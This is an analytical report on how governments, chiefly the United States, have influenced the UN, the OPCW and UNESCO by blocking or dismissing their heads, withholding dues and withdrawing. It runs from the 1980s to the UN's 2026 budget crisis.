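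The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies that its members destroy their chemical weapons, gives no member a veto. An Executive Council of 41 governments recommends a director-general, and the Conference of all members appoints one for a four-year term, renewable once. The UN secretary-general chooses the high commissioner for human rights, subject to the General Assembly's approval.

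Refusing the head a new term is much easier than dismissing them. When a term runs out, the head leaves unless members agree to renew it, so a government that can block the renewal needs no allies. Dismissal during a term requires members to agree, and the treaty may not provide for it at all. The OPCW's treaty did not, as its legal adviser pointed out in an opinion attached to the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002). The treaty also forbade governments to influence the director-general's work.

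In each of the four votes below, the United States wanted the head to leave office. The figures come from the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Nominate Secretary-General for Second Term* (1996), the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* and Reuters' *UN assembly approves four-year extension in mandate of rights chief* (2026).

| Vote | Proposal | What the US needed | For | Against | Abstained |
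|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, November 1996 | Second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, UN secretary-general | Its own veto | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| OPCW Executive Council, March 2002 | Call on José Bustani, the director-general, to resign | Two-thirds of all 41 members (28) | 17 | 5 | 18 |
| OPCW Conference, April 2002 | Dismiss Bustani | Two-thirds of those voting for or against (37 of 55) | 48 | 7 | 43 |
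| General Assembly, July 2026 | Second term for Volker Türk, human rights chief | A majority against | 144 | 10 | 13 |

The number of votes needed has varied widely, from one in 1996 to far more than ten in 2026. *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232* (Stanič, 2004) sets out how the OPCW's rules treated abstentions, which determined the result there. Under the Conference's rule, the Council's motion would have passed with 17 of 22 votes. Under the Council's rule, the Conference would have needed 97 of the OPCW's 145 members to dismiss Bustani, about twice as many as voted to do so.

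### The veto of Boutros-Ghali

By April 1996 the Clinton administration had decided to oppose a second term for Boutros-Ghali. Officials accused him of resisting reform of the UN bureaucracy. It was also an election year, and Republican candidates were using him as a symbol of what they disliked about the UN. A chronology by Global Policy Forum, which sympathizes with Boutros-Ghali, describes American attempts to avoid a vote. The United States reportedly offered him one extra year, and later a foundation in Geneva and the title of secretary-general emeritus. He turned down both offers.

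The veto removed Boutros-Ghali but did not settle who would succeed him. African governments at first refused to nominate anyone else. When they did nominate others, France blocked Kofi Annan, the head of UN peacekeeping, whom diplomats saw as the American candidate. The United States and Britain blocked the French-speaking candidates. France gave way on December 13, less than three weeks before Boutros-Ghali's term ended.

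The same rules have now produced another deadlock. Massoud's *Grynspan stays ahead in sixth UN Secretary General vote* (2026) reports that in October 2026 two permanent members opposed the front-runner, Rebeca Grynspan. Associated Press' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that the Council had not chosen anyone by December 4, with António Guterres due to leave at the end of the month. The UN Charter does not say what happens if the Council cannot agree.

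Annan moved quickly on reform. In late 1997, the General Assembly endorsed most of his proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.N. Reform in the 1997 General Assembly* (1998). The Assembly agreed to merge three economic and social departments, create the post of deputy secretary-general and cut 950 permanent posts over two years. It also approved a budget of $2.532 billion for 1998–1999, down 3 percent from $2.608 billion for the previous two years.

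The reforms changed how the secretariat worked. GAO reviewed them, and Johnson (2000), in *Reforms Are Progressing, but Overall Objectives Have Not Yet Been Achieved*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the heads of all UN departments and programs had met weekly since September 1997, whereas some had previously met only once a year. About 80 percent of staff got the highest rating under the old appraisal system, but in 1999 some 56 percent got the middle rating, "fully meets expectations". GAO found that 60 percent of Annan's 88 initiatives from 1997 were in place by December 2003.

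The change of secretary-general probably sped up reform but did not start it. The UN's budget had been held to zero real growth since the mid-1980s, and the UN had set up an inspector general's office in 1994, under Boutros-Ghali. In 1997 Congress was also considering a bill to pay overdue American dues in return for reforms, which would have put pressure on any secretary-general. An American official had told the New York Times that Congress would not pay if Boutros-Ghali stayed, but the bill failed that year even though he had left.

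### The dismissal of Bustani

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the OPCW since 1997. In May 2000 its members reappointed him by acclamation, a year early, for a term ending in May 2005. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, and later publicly accused him of mismanaging finances, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale.

Bustani denied this in OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002). He said his critics objected to his insistence on equal access for inspectors in every country and to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty. He also said they had rejected his offer of an independent inquiry. The United States owed €12 million for 2002 and had paid half. According to the Acronym Institute (2002), a disarmament research group, it reportedly threatened to withhold its dues, which were more than a fifth of the budget.

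After the Council motion failed, the United States called a special session of the Conference. OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) records that most European governments, Japan and India voted for dismissal. Russia, China and Brazil were among the seven against, and France abstained. The Conference's chairman then thanked Bustani, saying that under his leadership the OPCW had become one of the foremost disarmament organizations (OPCW 2002).

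The clearest change after Bustani's removal was in funding. The United States made its final payment for 2002 on May 15, about three weeks after the vote, according to Tregonning (2002), in *CWC Report*. Members' dues for 2003 rose by 9.9 percent, after zero growth from 1999 to 2001. But Bustani had told the Conference that large contributors would accept an increase of no more than 10 percent whoever was in charge, so his removal probably did not lead to a larger budget.

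The inspection program also changed. The OPCW planned 132 inspections of chemical industry sites for each of 2002 and 2003, but the number at general chemical plants, which handle none of the treaty's listed chemicals, rose from 32 to 60. Inspections of plants handling the lowest-risk listed chemicals fell from 42 to 18. The EU wanted more attention to general plants because some might be able to make weapons, while India objected that the shift went against the treaty. The timing alone does not link this change to the dismissal, and the totals do not show whether the new director-general gave way on equal access, which Bustani said was the reason for the campaign against him.

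The dismissal also disrupted the OPCW's work. The Latin American group at first declined to nominate a successor, and the organization had no permanent head for three months, until members appointed Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina by acclamation. Tregonning says the upheaval kept the Council from deciding several important issues.

### The tribunal's judgment

Bustani took his case to the ILO's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international organizations. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the Conference had made a political decision. The tribunal disagreed, holding that ending an official's appointment early was an administrative decision, even if made for political reasons.

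In July 2003 the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. The Conference had given only an "extremely vague" reason, lack of confidence, and Bustani had no chance to defend himself before an impartial body. More broadly, the tribunal argued that a fixed term protects the head's independence from political pressure only if the members who made the appointment cannot end it whenever they like. It accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair hearing.

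Bustani had not asked for his job back, and Pfirter had been in office for almost a year when the tribunal ruled. It awarded Bustani the pay he would have received until May 2005, less what the OPCW had already paid him on his departure, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs.

The judgment therefore made dismissal more expensive but still possible. Before the vote, three ambassadors had estimated the cost of ending Bustani's appointment at €217,335, far less than the €6 million the United States had yet to pay. A majority afraid of losing a large contributor could easily decide that the compensation is worth paying.

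### The vote on Türk

Türk, an Austrian lawyer, became the UN's human rights chief in 2022. He criticized Russia's war in Ukraine and Israel's conduct in Gaza, and called for investigations into deaths in American immigration custody. In July 2026 Guterres wrote to the UN's regional groups to say he meant to reappoint Türk. *UN human rights chief faces opposition in vote to extend his term* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the African group did not object, but several Latin American governments did. None of Türk's predecessors had served two full terms.

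The United States asked the General Assembly to postpone the vote by a week and lost. Just before the vote, its delegate warned that it would "immediately reassess our engagement, participation, and funding". Russia also lost its proposal to extend Türk's term only until December 31, when Guterres leaves, which would have let the next secretary-general choose the human rights chief. Any permanent member can veto candidates for secretary-general, so the proposal might have given Russia and the United States some indirect influence over a post they can't veto directly.

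A financial threat had worked at the OPCW but failed against Türk, probably in part because the other large contributors did not side with the United States this time. Most of Europe voted with it in 2002, but the EU fully backed Türk in 2026. Whether his reappointment counts as drift also depends on which states' wishes are used to judge it. The three governments he had criticized wanted him out, but 144 states were content to keep him.

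Türk's second term began on October 12 and will run until October 2030, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly approves reappointment of Volker Türk* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the threat has changed what his office investigates or how bluntly he speaks. He could become more cautious to protect his budget, or less cautious because he has already won his second term.

### What a new head can and cannot change

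Replacing the head can bring quick results where the office has wide powers over staff, spending and the agenda. Bustani lost his post less than two months after the United States asked him to resign. Annan could order senior managers to meet every week without first persuading a majority of governments.

Progress was slower where Annan needed other people's consent. He wanted the UN to tie its budget to results, but members had still not agreed by 2000, partly because some suspected it was a tactic for cutting spending. He could not order reforms at UN programs such as UNICEF, the children's fund, because they have their own governing bodies. Replacing the head also does little for a government that keeps losing votes, since the same majority will instruct the new one.

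A government also has to be a member to vote on the head. The United States and Britain had already left UNESCO when it changed its director-general in 1987, so they had no vote.

### The cost to independence

Many international organizations are useful because governments that distrust one another can all trust the staff. Iraq let in UN inspectors in 1991 although it would not accept American troops. If one government can remove the chief inspector, others have less reason to believe a report that clears its allies or accuses its enemies. The government that forced the removal also can no longer cite the inspectors' findings as independent evidence.

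Pressure on the head can do damage before a vote. According to an American statement published by the Acronym Institute, Bustani privately offered in April 2002 to let the United States choose his next deputy if that would avert the special session. The United States refused. If the account is accurate, Bustani was ready to give one member a senior post to save his job, even though he publicly defended equal treatment.

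A renewable term creates a milder form of the same problem, because a head who wants a second term has to avoid offending anyone who can block it. In 1996 Erskine Childers and Brian Urquhart argued for a single seven-year term for the secretary-general. This would remove the incentive to please members in order to be reappointed, but a poor choice would stay in office for longer.

The OPCW argued in its defense before the tribunal that a head without members' confidence endangers the whole organization. This is a serious argument, since a director-general whom most of the main funders distrust will struggle to do the job even if nobody can prove misconduct. Members could partly address this problem by writing grounds for dismissal into the treaty and having an impartial panel hear the case. The OPCW did not do so when it hired Pfirter. OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General*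 (2002) let him resign on six months' notice but still included no procedure for members to dismiss him.

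## Withholding dues from the United Nations

The United States already owed the UN more than $4 billion when it threatened in July 2026 to reassess its funding over Türk's second term. A government that has stopped paying gains less leverage by threatening to withhold money, though it can still offer to pay what it owes.

### What happens when a member does not pay

The UN bills its members in January and expects payment within 30 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, a state accepts a legal obligation to pay when it joins. A budget cap lowers what every member owes, but a member that withholds its dues still owes them as arrears, whatever its reason.

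The main penalty for withholding dues is in Article 19 of the UN Charter. A member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two years, unless the Assembly accepts that the member could not avoid falling behind. The penalty does not affect voting in the Security Council, so the United States would keep its veto there, but most members have no seat on the Council.

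Article 19 limits a member that wants to keep its vote to withholding about two years' dues in total. A member that owes $100 million a year, for example, can pay nothing for almost two years and still vote. After that, it has to pay about $100 million every year to keep its arrears below $200 million. In *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025), the former UN official Eugene Chen expected US arrears to pass $5.3 billion in 2026 unless the country paid, and estimated that it might need to pay around $1 billion to keep its vote in 2027.

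Few members owe enough for their withholding to matter. The smallest payers each owe $34,504 for 2026, according to Schaefer's (2026) testimony to Congress. The United States owes 22 percent of the regular budget, or about $759 million, and China owes 20 percent. The UN's main cash reserve for the regular budget is $250 million, enough for about 26 days of spending in 2026.

Until recently, a UN rule made shortages worse. The UN had to return unspent money to its members as credits against future dues, even if it had never received that money. Say the budget is $100 million and a member that owes $22 million pays nothing. The secretariat can spend only $78 million, and then has to credit the members with the "unspent" $22 million. About $4.8 million of that goes to the member that did not pay. The others deduct the remaining $17.2 million from their next dues, so the UN collects only $60.8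 million from them the following year, although they have paid everything they owe.

Cutting the budget does not solve the problem either, because the UN would still be missing 22 percent of the smaller budget. If members reduce it to $93 million and the same member still pays nothing, the others owe $72.5 million and the UN is $20.5 million short.

### The Kassebaum–Solomon amendment

Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the UN in the early 1980s, complained to Congress that countries that together paid more than 85 percent of the UN budget regularly voted against that budget and were outvoted by countries that together paid less than 10 percent. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favored cutting American funding, quotes her testimony. The United States was in the position of the large payer in the eleven-member example.

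Congress responded in August 1985 with an amendment named after Senator Nancy Kassebaum and Representative Gerald Solomon. It barred the United States, from fiscal year 1987, from paying more than 20 percent of the budget of the UN or any of its specialized agencies unless the organization gave members budget votes in proportion to their contributions. The American share of the UN budget was then 25 percent, so the law meant withholding a fifth of the country's dues.

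The UN could not easily meet this condition. Weighted voting would have required amending the Charter, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the members and all five permanent members of the Security Council. But Kassebaum later indicated she would accept a budget committee in which the big donors had strong influence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Cheer Adoption of Fiscal Reform by United Nations*. This was a concession the other members could realistically make.

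In December 1986 the General Assembly adopted resolution 41/213, which kept one vote for each country but agreed that the 21-member Committee for Programme and Coordination should decide budget questions by consensus. The Assembly routinely elected the United States to the committee, so the United States could now hold up a budget it disliked. In *Assessing the United Nations 41st General Assembly*, the Heritage Foundation objected that the procedure was not binding, since the Assembly could still vote if consensus failed.

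Withholding very probably caused this concession. The Assembly acted sixteen months after Congress set its condition, and the majority had little other reason to give up some of its power over the budget. The practice has lasted, and the Assembly adopted the 2026 budget without a vote.

But the consensus procedure that the United States won by withholding dues also lets other members block decisions. An advisory committee recommends budget cuts, which take effect unless the Fifth Committee, where all members negotiate the budget, decides otherwise. *Budget Battles at the UN* (Datt, 2025), a study for the campaign group International Service for Human Rights, draws on interviews with 37 diplomats, officials and experts. Datt found that China blocks consensus when other governments try to reverse cuts to human rights work. This helps China cut programs that many Western governments want to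 protect.

The United States was slow to pay even after it got this concession. The Los Angeles Times' 1987 editorial *Meeting Our U.N. Obligations* complained that Congress was about to withhold more money and urged it to pay the old debts. It also warned that withholding could cripple WHO just as the agency was organizing a response to AIDS. The law covered specialized agencies like WHO, which had no control over how the General Assembly voted. Governments that had compromised in 1986 had good reason to doubt that another concession would bring in the money.

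### The Helms–Biden agreement

By the late 1990s the United States owed so much that it was again close to losing its vote. In November 1999 Congress passed a law, named after Senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden, that offered to pay $926 million of old debts in stages as the UN met a list of conditions. The main conditions had mixed results.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The UN does not tax Americans or create a standing army | It did neither, so nothing had to change |
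| The US share of the regular budget falls from 25 to 22 percent | Met in December 2000, and still 22 percent in 2026 |
| The US share of the peacekeeping budget falls to 25 percent | Not met: the share fell, but was still 26.15 percent in 2026 |

In 2001 Congress relaxed the peacekeeping condition and released the largest payment. It had got most of what it wanted, and if it had kept withholding the money, the United States would still have owed it and would have been blamed for not paying.

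The lower US share of the regular budget is the clearest gain from withholding, because other governments had little other reason to pay a larger share. The reduction of three percentage points is worth about $104 million a year under the 2026 budget. It changed who pays for the UN but did not by itself change what the secretariat does. The law contributed less to the management reforms of those years, since Annan had begun his program two years before Congress passed the law.

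The agreement also left one source of arrears in place, Congress's 1994 cap on American peacekeeping payments at 25 percent of the total. The assessed American share is 26.15 percent of a $5.1 billion peacekeeping budget, so the cap adds about $59 million a year to the arrears. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) puts the debt from this gap at more than $1 billion.

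### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

The UN has been short of cash since at least 2019, but the shortage became much worse when the United States paid nothing in 2025. By December 1, members owed the regular budget $1.586 billion, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. In January 2026 Guterres warned governments of "imminent financial collapse". UN officials attributed 95 percent of the regular-budget arrears to the United States, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes* (2026).

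Despite the $160 million payment in February, the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said in July that the regular budget had no cash beyond August. He planned to pay for the annual meeting of world leaders in September by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", as reported in The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). China also contributed to the shortage, as it still owed about $430 million of its 2026 dues.

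In April, the United States reportedly told other members that it would pay a "significant" part of its debt in 2026 if Guterres changed the pension system and cut more senior posts, among other reforms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). In August, the State Department told Congress it planned to pay $725 million toward the regular budget and $125 million for peacekeeping in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026).

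The $725 million seems to have arrived. American arrears to the regular budget fell from $2.04 billion at the end of April to $1.31 billion at the end of September, while peacekeeping arrears rose from $2.25 billion to $2.95 billion. The September figures come from Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

These payments may have been a reward for reform, but the State Department did not explain them when Reuters asked. Together with the February payment, they come to $1.01 billion, very close to what Chen had estimated the United States would need to pay to keep its vote. Even so, *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt* (Pamuk and Farge, 2026) reports Chen's view that the country would probably lose its vote in January 2027 without further payments. The risk of losing its vote under Article 19 could therefore explain the payments at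 least as well as satisfaction with the UN's reforms.

On June 30, 2026, the Assembly approved a four-year trial of a new rule on credits, under which the UN returns unspent money only if it has the cash. Without the change, it would have had to return $420 million of the regular budget in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). Members changed the rule because of the cash shortage, and the change will make future withholding less damaging.

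### How members fought over the 2026 budget

Guterres had started a reform program called UN80 in March 2025 to save money, review nearly 4,000 mandates that governments had given the UN, and merge overlapping bodies. He first proposed a 2026 budget of $3.715 billion, then lowered it to $3.238 billion. His revised plan would have cut resources by about 15 percent and posts by almost 19 percent.

Delegates responded with 774 amendments, which filled more than 130 pages. Lynch obtained an internal memo that listed hundreds of them (*Inside the UN's budget showdown*, 2025). The table gives examples.

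| Government or group | What it wanted to cut | What it wanted to protect or add |
|---|---|---|
| United States | All funding for UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees; $3.8 million for travel; $160,800 for furniture and equipment | The cuts Guterres had proposed |
| Russia and Belarus | The search for people who went missing in Syria under Assad | Jobs for Russian interpreters; free language courses for diplomats' families |
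| China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries | | More jobs for people from developing countries; cheap parking at headquarters |
| Israel | All funding for UNRWA | More money to combat antisemitism; a "Meatless Monday" menu |
| Switzerland | | Posts in Geneva, because it said moving them would cost more than it saved in 2026 |

The United States threatened to end all its contributions if the budget funded UNRWA, but diplomats expected the budget to do so anyway. The threat was weak partly because the United States was already paying nothing, so defying it would not have reduced the UN's current income.

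With only weeks left before the new year, members could not negotiate hundreds of changes one by one. On December 30 they adopted a package close to Guterres's plan, with a budget of $3.45 billion, about 7 percent less than in 2025 but roughly $200 million more than he had asked for, according to the United Nations. The package abolished about 2,900 posts. Russia and Cuba forced votes on two last amendments and lost by 84 to 14 and 80 to 20 (United Nations, 2025).

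The talks on the 2027 budget opened with a smaller cut. On October 13, 2026, Guterres proposed a budget of $3.3 billion, which is $40.8 million, or 1.2 percent, below the approved 2026 level, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). He also proposed downgrading 14 senior positions, abolishing some high-level posts and moving more staff to cheaper cities, especially Nairobi. The Fifth Committee has until the end of December to agree on the budget.

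### How much of the reform came from withholding

Carter (2026), in *Michael Waltz says U.N. cuts topped $1 billion in six months*, reports that two US envoys credited the administration with securing more than $1 billion in UN budget cuts. The 2026 regular budget was $270 million smaller than the previous one, and members cut the peacekeeping budget by 10 percent, or about $570 million. Those two cuts make up most of the claimed total, but the figures do not show who caused them.

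The cash shortage probably made the cuts deeper and faster. The secretariat had less than six weeks to prepare the budget, which is hard to explain as ordinary reform. The proposal to reduce senior posts in 2027 also matches one of the American conditions from April, although such cuts already fitted the aims of UN80. Guterres might well have started a reform program anyway, since the UN has one every five to ten years, and China and Japan also supported cost-cutting.

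The conditions of 1985 and 1999 worked better partly because they included specific changes that governments could adopt by vote, such as a new budget procedure or a lower American share. A demand for a more efficient secretariat is harder to assess, because the United States can more easily show that the UN has shrunk than that it works better. The State Department's inspector general found in January 2026 that the bureau responsible for UN reform "struggled to identify practical performance indicators" for measuring progress.

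### What the secretariat stops paying for

The United States has publicly objected to particular UN activities, but those objections account for very little of its debt to the UN. It has withheld about $153.4 million on policy grounds, including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council. The $153.4 million is less than 4 percent of what it owed in May 2026.

Even those deductions do not reliably reduce funding for their targets, because dues to the regular budget go into a common pool. When the United States deducts $10.6 million for the Human Rights Council, the UN as a whole is short by that much, and the secretariat decides what to delay. Peacekeeping is different because the UN bills members separately for most missions, so the United States can pay for missions it supports and leave others unpaid.

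A secretariat that is running out of cash has to cut whatever spending it can stop quickly. It can leave a vacancy unfilled or delay a payment much more easily than it can end a permanent contract. About 55 percent of the 2,681 posts that Guterres first marked for elimination were already vacant, so they were easy to abolish whether or not the work was useful. Ronny Patz, who studies UN finances, told Lynch that the UN was making "the easiest cuts possible in the shortest time available".

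The UN human rights office lost 13 percent of its budget in real terms in 2024 and 27 percent in the first half of 2025. Datt attributes the losses to American non-payment and late payment by China. Some American officials may welcome the cuts, given their complaints about the Human Rights Council. But the office also investigates governments that the United States criticizes, and American non-payment gave China and Russia much of the funding reduction they had sought for years.

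The Trump administration says the UN's core mission is peace and security, and it has asked mainly for cuts to other work. Yet by September 2026, peacekeeping made up 69 percent of what the United States owed. According to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026), unpaid dues had by then also forced the UN to cut peacekeeping operations.

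## The US and UK withdrawals from UNESCO, 1983–1985

A member that leaves an organization stops owing new dues, unlike one that only withholds them. UNESCO lost a quarter of its members' dues when the United States left at the end of 1984. Britain and Singapore left a year later.

UNESCO's constitution had no exit clause until 1954, when members added one after Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia announced they were leaving. According to *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*, a collection of official letters and reports, notice takes effect on December 31 of the year after a member gives it. A member waits between one and two years, depending on when it gives notice. The US secretary of state, George Shultz, gave notice on December 28, 1983, so the United States had to wait a year and three days. If he had written a week later, it would have stayed until the end of 1985 and taken part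 in the next General Conference, the meeting of all members that approves UNESCO's program and budget every two years.

UNESCO's budget for 1984–1985 was $374.4 million, and the United States owed $86.2 million of it, or 25 percent of all members' dues. By leaving halfway through, it avoided about $43 million in dues for 1985, which was 11.5 percent of the two-year budget.

*IPC Meeting on UNESCO, November 9, 1984, 2:00 P.M* (Hill, 1984) collects papers for senior American officials on the US decision to withdraw. They include the December 1983 memo in which Gregory Newell, the assistant secretary of state responsible for international organizations, recommended leaving and complained about UNESCO's politics, budget and management.

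### Political programs

Newell argued that UNESCO brought politics into almost every subject and was hostile to free markets and a free press. He thought its disarmament studies favored the Soviet Union. He also feared that its work on "collective rights", meaning the rights of peoples or states, would weaken the rights of individuals.

The best-known dispute was over the New World Information and Communication Order. In the 1970s developing countries complained that a few rich countries supplied most of the world's news and covered poorer countries badly. Many Western governments agreed there was an imbalance but disliked the proposed remedies. *UNESCO Membership* (McHugh, 2003) describes a 1976 draft declaration that would have made states responsible for the international activities of all mass media under their jurisdiction. Western delegates saw this as a threat to press freedom. Other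 proposals would have licensed journalists or set codes of conduct for them. Congress passed a law to stop paying dues if UNESCO put such rules into effect, but UNESCO never adopted any.

The U.S. National Commission for UNESCO, an advisory body Congress had set up in 1946, replied to the complaints in a June 1984 pamphlet. It estimated that the programs the State Department considered "highly politicized" took about 1 percent of the annual budget. It counted 49 resolutions on communications at the 1983 General Conference and judged 33 of them harmless to press freedom. The Soviet Union and East Germany withdrew the worst of the others before they reached the floor.

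The commission wanted to stay in UNESCO, so its count may be generous. But Edmund Hennelly, a Mobil executive who led the American delegation, went to the conference expecting to support withdrawal, and he called the meeting one of the least politicized in recent memory.

The political programs came mainly from a majority of UNESCO's members. Developing countries had proposed the new information order, and by the 1980s they had most of the votes. Staff also had some influence because they drafted many of the conference's resolutions. But the members approved the program, and even the United States had joined the consensus on UNESCO's six-year plan in 1982.

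### Budget growth

Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, UNESCO's director-general since 1974, proposed a 1984–1985 budget with real growth of 6.1 percent, the most of any UN agency. He had first asked for 9 percent, and in late 1982 the General Conference had told him to plan for 4 to 6 percent. According to the State Department, the countries that voted against that instruction or abstained paid 85 percent of the dues.

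In November 1983 the conference had three budgets to choose from, according to GAO's *Improvements Needed In UNESCO's Management, Personnel, Financial, And Budgeting Practices* (1984).

| Proposed by | Budget ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland | 360.6 | Rejected by 101 votes to 11, with 19 abstentions |
| Five Nordic countries | 374.4 | Adopted by 126 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions |
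| M'Bow | 384.9 | Withdrawn in favor of the Nordic proposal |

The United States cast the only vote against the Nordic compromise. It wanted a budget $13.8 million smaller, which would have saved it about $1.7 million a year. That is a small sum to leave an organization over, so the repeated defeats probably mattered more than the money.

The two sides could not agree on whether the budget had grown. UNESCO put real growth at about 3.6 to 4.3 percent, and the American government put it at 3.8 to 5.5 percent. But M'Bow told Shultz that the budget had fallen by 13 percent in constant dollars. Exchange rates help explain the confusion, because UNESCO set its budget in dollars but spent over 60 percent of it in French francs. For example, a 490-franc program costs $100 when a dollar buys 4.90 francs. If the program grows by 4 percent and the dollar rises to 6.45 francs, it costs $79.

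The staff made these figures harder to follow. They had usually calculated the budget at January's exchange rate, but this time they used the previous year's average, which produced a higher dollar total. GAO found that members could not easily tell where the budget had grown or by how much. M'Bow and his staff were responsible for requesting more money and for presenting the request badly, but a majority of members had chosen to let the budget grow.

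### M'Bow's management

Members had reappointed M'Bow in 1980 for seven years, so they could not deny him another term until 1987. Time's *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO* says that his personnel director was his wife's cousin, and that he reportedly answered American protests about the budget by accusing the United States of racism.

The most careful account of M'Bow's management came from GAO. Two House committees asked it for a review in February 1984. GAO's staff worked at UNESCO's Paris headquarters from April to mid-July and interviewed more than 100 employees. M'Bow cooperated on the understanding that GAO would not audit the accounts, which Britain's National Audit Office already checked and had certified. GAO was not able to see personnel files or all of the internal audit reports, and it took no position on whether the United States should leave.

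GAO's report, published on November 30, 1984, described a secretariat in which M'Bow made most of the important decisions and many of the routine ones. He personally approved every extension of an employee's contract, between 480 and 600 a year. He had left the post of deputy director-general empty for nearly three years, and employees said routine decisions often had to wait while he was traveling. M'Bow told GAO that many of his staff avoided making decisions and wanted him to make them. Others said the staff had stopped trying to make decisions because they thought he wanted to make them all himself.

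UNESCO took almost a year on average to fill a professional post, so managers hired temporary staff and consultants instead. In 1983 it recruited 64 professionals through its regular procedure and employed about 1,500 on short contracts. UNESCO also did not always follow the regular procedure when filling posts. In February 1984 M'Bow appointed someone who had not applied for the job.

GAO also found weak control over some of the spending. Under one program, UNESCO gave out $9.9 million in grants between 1981 and 1983 with little proof of how the recipients used them. M'Bow approved $17,800 from another fund for a member of the Executive Board, the body of 51 governments that was supposed to supervise him. He first refused, but gave way when the Board's secretary pressed him. Newell accused M'Bow of using program money to reward countries that supported him. GAO's findings show that he could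 have done this, but not that he did.

UNESCO had no effective way to tell which of its programs worked. A group of current and former staff found overlapping activities in 57 of its 186 subprograms. Those activities cost $11.5 million, about 3 percent of the budget, and merging them would have saved only part of that. M'Bow did not give the group's report to the Board because he considered it an internal matter.

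This was the complaint for which M'Bow and his staff were most clearly responsible, but the members had also neglected their job. The external auditors made the same recommendation about computer records three years in a row, and the Board did not make the secretariat act on it. In 1979 the Board had also commissioned a study of how to improve the budget document, and then ignored its advice. The United States and nine other Western governments had seats on the Board.

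### The year of waiting

In December 1983 President Reagan's national security adviser wrote that the president would review the decision to withdraw if "concrete changes" appeared during 1984. Within a week, Newell told reporters there was "no conceivable way" UNESCO could change enough. In his memo, he had acknowledged that the United States might reverse the decision but advised staying firm.

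In March 1984 the State Department appointed a 13-member panel to monitor UNESCO's progress. In May the Executive Board set up a temporary committee on reform, which included Britain, France and the Soviet Union, and M'Bow announced five working groups. Newell did not send M'Bow his detailed suggestions for reform until July 13, when more than half the notice year had passed.

Americans disagreed about how clear the demands were. Shultz later told M'Bow that UNESCO knew "just what changes" the United States wanted. But Leonard Sussman, a vice chairman of the National Commission, said in December that Washington had not given even its closest allies a specific list of grievances (Kroeger 1984, *UNESCO Pullout*).

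Newell told Congress that the concessions were inadequate. The table sets what UNESCO did beside his objections, as McHugh and GAO report them.

| American concern | What UNESCO did in 1984 | Newell's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Budget growth | The Board recommended zero growth for 1986–1987 | An amendment left room for 2 percent |
| Oversight | The Board adopted its committee's reforms by consensus | It created no machinery to carry them out |
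| M'Bow's control | He let two senior officials make appointments below the top level | The management changes did not go far enough |
| Political programs | The Board did not cut or end the programs the United States had criticized | The programs continued |
| Protection for the Western minority | The Board did not accept the American proposals | Nobody suggested an alternative |

Some of these objections were stronger than others. The possible 2 percent increase came to $8 million, of which the United States would have paid about $2 million. The Board had also made some arrangement for carrying out the reforms by keeping its committee to oversee them. But the Western countries could still lose every vote, and UNESCO still had the programs the United States had complained about most.

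UNESCO could hardly have met the last of these demands in the time available. Maarten Mourik, the Dutch ambassador, pointed out that structural changes required action by the General Conference, which would not meet until the fall of 1985. Members could have called a special session, as they had four times before, but they had to circulate any constitutional amendment six months before voting on it. An amendment proposed on the day of Newell's letter could not have passed before January 1985. The United States could have extended its notice by a year to wait for the conference, but Newell ruled that out.

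The monitoring panel reported to Shultz on November 27. It listed several steps toward reform but found no substantial change in UNESCO. Shultz confirmed the withdrawal in a letter dated December 20. The United States left on December 31 but kept an observer mission in Paris.

In *The UNESCO Case*, Imber doubts that any evidence from 1984 could have changed the American decision. Newell's remarks to reporters support this view. If other members believed that the United States would leave whatever they did, they had little reason to give up programs they valued. They may have agreed to limit the budget partly because they would soon lose American dues, and partly to keep other Western countries from leaving.

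### For and against leaving

Newell argued that the United States could not change UNESCO much as a member and could get most of the benefits of membership elsewhere. The State Department planned to use 18 American and international agencies to spend the $47 million a year it had been paying UNESCO. Newell also expected the withdrawal to make other UN agencies behave better, and he told a Senate committee that losing a quarter of its resources could force UNESCO to set priorities.

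The Heritage Foundation had campaigned for withdrawal, and its publication *UNESCO* (Lasater, 1984) also argues that a great power invites contempt if it announces a decision and then backs down. It adds that the threat alone had already produced more serious interest in reform than ever before, so carrying it out would keep up the pressure. The point about credibility is reasonable for future threats, but it left UNESCO's members with little to gain by making concessions during the notice year.

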